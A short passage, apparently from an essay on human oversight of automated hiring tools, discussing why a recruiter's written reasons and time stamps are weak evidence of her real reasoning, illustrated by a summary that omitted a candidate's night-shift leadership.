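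Written reasons are weak evidence if someone adds them after a complaint. Langer and colleagues point out that, in hindsight, an organisation could justify almost any oversight arrangement as the best possible one. A time stamp helps by showing whether the recruiter wrote her reasons before seeing the score, after seeing it or after the candidate complained, but it doesn't show whether they were her real reasons. She may sincerely write that a candidate lacked leadership experience without realising that she got the idea from a summary that left out the candidate's two years running a night shift.
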